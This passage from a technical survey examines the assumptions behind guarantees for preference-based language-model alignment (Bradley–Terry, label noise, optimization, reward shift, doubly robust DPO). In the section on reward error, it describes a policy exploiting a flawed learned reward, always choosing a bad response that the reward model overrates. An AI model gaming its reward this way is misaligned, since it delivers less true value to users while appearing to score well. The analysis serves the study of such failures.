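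The linear part of the regret bound can be hard to detect for many rounds. With d = 10, a logarithmic factor of 100 and ζ = 0.05, it exceeds the logarithmic part only after 400,000 rounds. At 10,000 rounds, the length of Lee and colleagues' simulations, it makes up about 2.5% of the bound, so a regret curve that looks logarithmic over that length is weak evidence that the class is correctly specified.

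The algorithm behind this bound adds ζ to its usual exploration bonus so that it stays optimistic even though its model is wrong. This requires knowing ζ. When it is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several candidate values and choosing between them with a model-selection method. They also analyse problems with H successive decisions, where the linear part grows as H³. Treating a 100-token response as 100 decisions instead of one would multiply the linear part by a million.

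The learner in this theorem receives numerical rewards, and Hong and colleagues leave preference labels to future work. Their main text contains no experiments, but a small bandit simulation could easily test the prediction. An experimenter could add to the true reward a term that the learner's formula lacks, then check whether doubling the term's size quadruples the final slope of the regret curve. Solver errors also make regret grow linearly, so the experimenter would need to rule them out first.

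### Flipping labels on purpose

The Bradley–Terry model allows for only one kind of noise, in which people often disagree about close pairs and rarely about clear ones. Annotators also misread answers or click the wrong button. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies such errors by reversing each label with probability ε. It also tests noise that makes all preferences less certain.

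Their theorem concerns accuracy, the share of new pairs on which training moves the policy towards the preferred response. Each prompt is a point on a sphere, in one of two clusters with opposite preferred answers. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error rate stays close to zero until ε comes within a certain distance of one half, and that distance shrinks as the number of labels grows. Equivalently, the number of labels needed to keep the error rate close to zero grows at least like 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for false labels in the theorems on privacy. This factor is 4 at ε = 0.25 and 100 at ε = 0.45. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and accuracy is 50%.

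In simulations with 512-dimensional points, Im and Li varied the noise rate ε from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025. They tested five levels of cluster concentration and sample sizes of 200, 600 and 2,000, averaging 100 runs for each setting. With tight clusters, accuracy hardly changed at low noise and fell roughly linearly near ε = 0.5. With looser clusters or fewer samples, accuracy began to fall at lower noise. DPO, IPO and SLiC all showed this pattern.

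They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's datasets for testing model behaviour, with noise from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05 and 10 runs per setting. They chose these datasets because the labels start out fairly clean, whereas Anthropic's better-known helpfulness and harmlessness data already contain an estimated 25% to 30% noise. The table shows the distance between the average internal representations of the two kinds of prompt before training:

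| Model | "Desire to remove safety precautions" | "Willingness to make acausal trades" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

The behaviour with the larger distance between clusters tolerated more noise. Robustness across models followed the same order as the distances, with the instruction-tuned model the most robust and the smallest model the least. This is good evidence that separation matters, and it extends to full fine-tuning, which the theory does not cover. It is weaker evidence for the theorem itself, which requires a "sufficiently large" angle between the clusters. The representations have a length of about 140, so by a rough calculation the clusters for Llama-3.1-8B are only about 2 degrees apart for one behaviour and 8 for the other. The task is also close to a yes-or-no question, since the theory treats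 each response as a single token.

Accuracy can also be perfect when the learned policy is suboptimal. Suppose an annotator reverses 20% of labels in the two-response example, so that the better response wins 64% of comparisons instead of 73%. With unlimited labels, DPO ranks the two responses correctly but learns a reward difference of 0.57 instead of 1. Its policy gives the better response a probability of 0.26, while the optimal policy gives it 0.45. The resulting suboptimality gap is 0.040, which is more than a quarter of the reference policy's gap of 0.147, and more labels would not reduce it.

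Randomly flipped labels also violate the Bradley–Terry model. If three responses have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 and 10% of the labels are reversed, the log-odds for neighbouring responses fall from 2 to 1.42, and those for the outer pair fall from 4 to 2.05, which is no longer the sum of the other two. A learner that knows the flip rate can correct for it, as in the theorems on private labels. Neither the theorem nor the experiment includes errors that favour one kind of answer, such as long answers.

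### Does training reach the minimum?

Like the XPO theorem, most of the guarantees assume that training finds the exact minimizer of its objective. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) casts doubt on this assumption. According to a summary by Wills and colleagues, methods such as DPO often improve preference accuracy only modestly, which may be partly due to the influence of the reference model.

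The two-response example shows how the reference model could have that effect. The reference policy gives the worse response nine times the probability of the better one, and even the optimal policy gives the worse response more than half of the probability. A policy that minimizes the DPO loss exactly therefore ranks this pair incorrectly. It would rank the pair correctly only if the reward difference exceeded β · log 9, which is 1.1 in this example. The reference policy's probabilities for whole responses often differ by far more. If it gives the better response a log-probability 30 lower and β is 0.1, the reward difference must exceed 3 for the optimal policy to rank the pair correctly, which means that people must prefer the better response at least 95% of the time.

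Accuracy can therefore mean either how often the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, or how often training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other response's. Wills and colleagues call the second measure contextual preference accuracy, and it is the only one the DPO loss targets. A low score on the first measure is evidence of failed optimization only to the extent that the exact minimizer of the loss would have scored higher.

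Even small optimization errors can greatly reduce accuracy. Wills and colleagues prove that contextual preference accuracy falls short of its maximum by at most √(2 × excess loss), and this bound is nearly tight. Suppose people prefer one response 60% of the time on every pair, and the model puts the probability at just under 50%. Its loss is 0.693, compared with a minimum of 0.673, so training would look almost finished. But the model picks the less popular response every time, so its accuracy is 40% instead of the maximum 60%.

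Zhang and Ranganath later found that success in optimizing the objective predicts performance better than the choice of objective does, which is hard to reconcile with theorems that assume the minimizer has been found. A simulated labeller would allow a more direct test, since its probabilities determine the lowest possible loss. The excess loss in the theorem is the model's loss on new pairs minus this minimum. It combines all the sources of error, but comparing the loss on the training pairs with that of a much longer run would give some idea of how much is due to optimization.

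Im and Li's theorem covers training that stops after a limited number of gradient steps, which is closer to common practice than assuming that training reaches the minimum of the loss.

### Small reward error, large loss of reward

Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model can have low error on its training distribution and still lead to high regret, meaning that the policy trained on it gets much less true reward than the best policy would. For example, a reference policy might give an ordinary response, with a true reward of 0.5, 99.9% of the time and a bad response, with a true reward of 0, the other 0.1%. If the reward model scores the ordinary response correctly but gives the bad one a 1, its mean squared error is only 0.001. A policy that maximizes the learned reward will always give the bad response, so its true reward is 0 instead of 0.5.

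A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. The optimal policy for the learned reward gives the bad response 0.3% of the time with β = 0.5 and 96% of the time with β = 0.05. The penalty lets this policy multiply the odds of the bad response by e^(0.5/β), which is 2.7 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.05. At β = 0.05, the reward model would therefore need a squared error far below 0.00005, and few test sets are large enough to check this.

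Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage. They compare the objective that a developer can compute, which uses the learned reward and a sample of responses, with the true regularized objective. With n prompts and K responses to each, the two differ by at most

(1 + 2βτ) · [ √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)) ] + C · √L + β · E[ amount clipped ]

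L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. C is the square root of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the policy's prompts and responses from that distribution, so C · √L is the same product of coverage and error as in the proof for χPO. τ is a limit on the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy. Developers often clip this log-ratio to keep rare extreme values from destabilizing training.

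For the policy that always gives the bad response, C is 31.6 and √L is 0.0316. Their product is 1, which is exactly how much the reward model overrates that policy, so the reward term can't be improved in general.

A shift in prompts can increase the reward error, just as a shift in responses can. If coding questions make up 2% of the labelled prompts but 20% of the prompts in use, this shift alone can multiply the error by 1.6.

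Clipping log-ratios at a low threshold τ reduces sampling noise but changes the objective, and no amount of data removes that change. Tang and colleagues show that the best threshold clips a share of log-ratios equal to twice the bracketed term in the bound. With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each and δ = 0.05, this is the top 14%, and the share falls as the sample grows. A version of the theorem also covers a policy chosen after looking at the results, which is a very common practice. At β = 0.1 and τ = 10, picking the best of ten checkpoints raises the sampling part of the bound modestly, from 0.21 to 0.27.

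The main text has no experiments, and for language models the bound is usually too loose to test. C is at least e^(KL/2), so at a KL divergence of 10 it is at least 148. A reward model with a typical error of 0.01 then has a bound above 1, the entire reward range. The clipping term can also make the bound this loose, since it is at least 1 when β = 0.1, τ = 10 and the KL divergence is 20.

L cannot be computed from preference labels, because it requires the true rewards. A gold reward model would supply them, and an experimenter could then compare the actual error on the policy's responses with C · √L at small divergences. Gao and colleagues' curves already agree with the bound in direction, since the learned reward became less reliable as the policy moved away from its starting point.

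### Needing only one of two models to be right

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) responds to these problems with an algorithm that tolerates some wrong assumptions. (This is a different group from the one that tested judges for transitivity.) Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) looks for the policy that most often beats the reference policy, a goal that makes sense whether or not a reward function exists.

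The difficulty is to estimate that win rate from old labels. One approach trains a preference model and uses its predictions, which are biased if the model is wrong. Another reweights the labels by how much more often the new policy would give each response, which requires the correct probabilities under the reference policy. Those may be unknown if, for example, several models wrote the responses. DRPO starts with the prediction and corrects it with the reweighted errors of the preference model:

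predicted win rate + average of ½ · [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] · (label − predicted probability)

Here w(y) is the policy's probability of y divided by the estimated reference probability, and the label is 1 if y₁ won and 0 otherwise. If the preference model is right, its errors average zero, so the weights don't matter. If the preference model is wrong but the weights are right, the correction removes the model's bias.

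In the first two-response example, a policy that always gives the better response beats the reference policy 70.8% of the time. Suppose the wrong preference model predicts 50% for every pair, and the wrong reference policy gives the better response a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1. With unlimited labels, the estimates are:

| | Reference policy right | Reference policy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model right | 70.8% | 70.8% |
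| Preference model wrong | 70.8% | 60.4% |

The same structure carries over to the trained policy. If Bradley–Terry holds, Xu and colleagues bound the reward gap between the reward-maximizing policy and the learned one. Apart from terms for β and the sample size, the bounds contain

- the error of the reward model, for PPO,
- the error of the reference policy, for DPO, and
- the product of the two errors, for DRPO.

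If both errors shrink like n^(−1/4), PPO and DPO are limited to that rate, while the product of the errors shrinks like 1/√n. The advantage over DPO disappears when the developer knows the reference policy exactly, as when the responses come from the model that training starts from. A similar theorem, which does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, bounds the shortfall in win rate against the reference policy.

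DRPO still needs coverage because its weights must stay bounded. The weights can be extremely large for whole responses, and the implementation clips them, which loses some of the protection in the theorem.

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of the theorem's assumptions. They generated film reviews with a fine-tuned model, labelled them with a sentiment classifier, and trained a policy with DPO. The policy's true win rate against the reference policy was 68.1%. They then estimated this number with each combination of a right or wrong preference model and a right or wrong reference policy, 500 times per setting. The wrong preference model gave random probabilities, and the wrong reference policy was the model before fine-tuning. With both wrong, the error was much larger than in the other three cases and hardly fell beyond 800 labels. With one right, it became small at moderate sample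 sizes, and with both right it was close to zero at 1,500 labels. Few experiments in this field vary a theorem's assumptions so cleanly, although this one tests the estimate of a win rate and not the training of a policy.

The training experiments are harder to interpret. On Reddit summaries, where the assumed reference policy had been trained on only part of the data, GPT-4o preferred DRPO to seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. This fits the theory, but no run used a correct reference policy to test whether the advantage would then shrink. The 98.5% win rate was against IPO, which has the same underlying goal as DRPO, and a margin that wide may partly reflect poor tuning of IPO. Every win rate is a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, which would fit 200 comparisons each. If so, the 57.5% win rate against ORPO, the closest rival, is barely distinguishable from a tie.

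On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DRPO beat PPO in 57% of comparisons when both used the same Bradley–Terry preference model, and it roughly tied with DPO. With a general preference model, DRPO did best on prompts like those in training. On AlpacaEval 2, it only matched the variants of DPO designed for noisy labels. Xu and colleagues point out that their preference model did not allow for label noise.

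The table lists each assumption with the evidence on it and examples of the guarantees that need it.

| Assumption | How researchers tested it | What they found | Guarantees that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences follow Bradley–Terry | Theory of triangle-curl (Wills and colleagues); transitivity of model judges (Xu, Ruis and colleagues) | Larger networks can't remove the excess loss; violations of transitivity on 4% to 23% of instructions, some perhaps due to erratic verdicts | XPO, SE-POPO, χPO, RPO, greedy sampling with rewards |
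| The class contains the optimum | Regret bound for a wrong class (Hong and colleagues) | Regret may grow by ζ²/β per round; no experiment in the main text | XPO, greedy sampling, SPPO |
| Labels carry only the modelled noise | Flip rates from 0 to 0.5 in simulations and on two behaviours (Im and Li) | Accuracy holds up when the two kinds of prompt are well separated; the suboptimality gap was not measured | All guarantees based on Bradley–Terry, except those that model the flips |
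| Training minimizes the objective | Preference accuracy of trained models (Chen, Malladi and colleagues) | Often only modest gains, which the reference model may partly explain | XPO, χPO, SPPO |
| Small training error means small loss of reward | Counterexample (Fluri and colleagues); bound under reward shift (Tang and colleagues) | False in general; true if the training data cover the policy's responses well enough | PPO with a fixed reward model, χPO, RPO |
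| The preference model or the reference policy is right | Film reviews with one or both wrong (Xu and colleagues) | One correct model is enough to estimate a win rate | DRPO |
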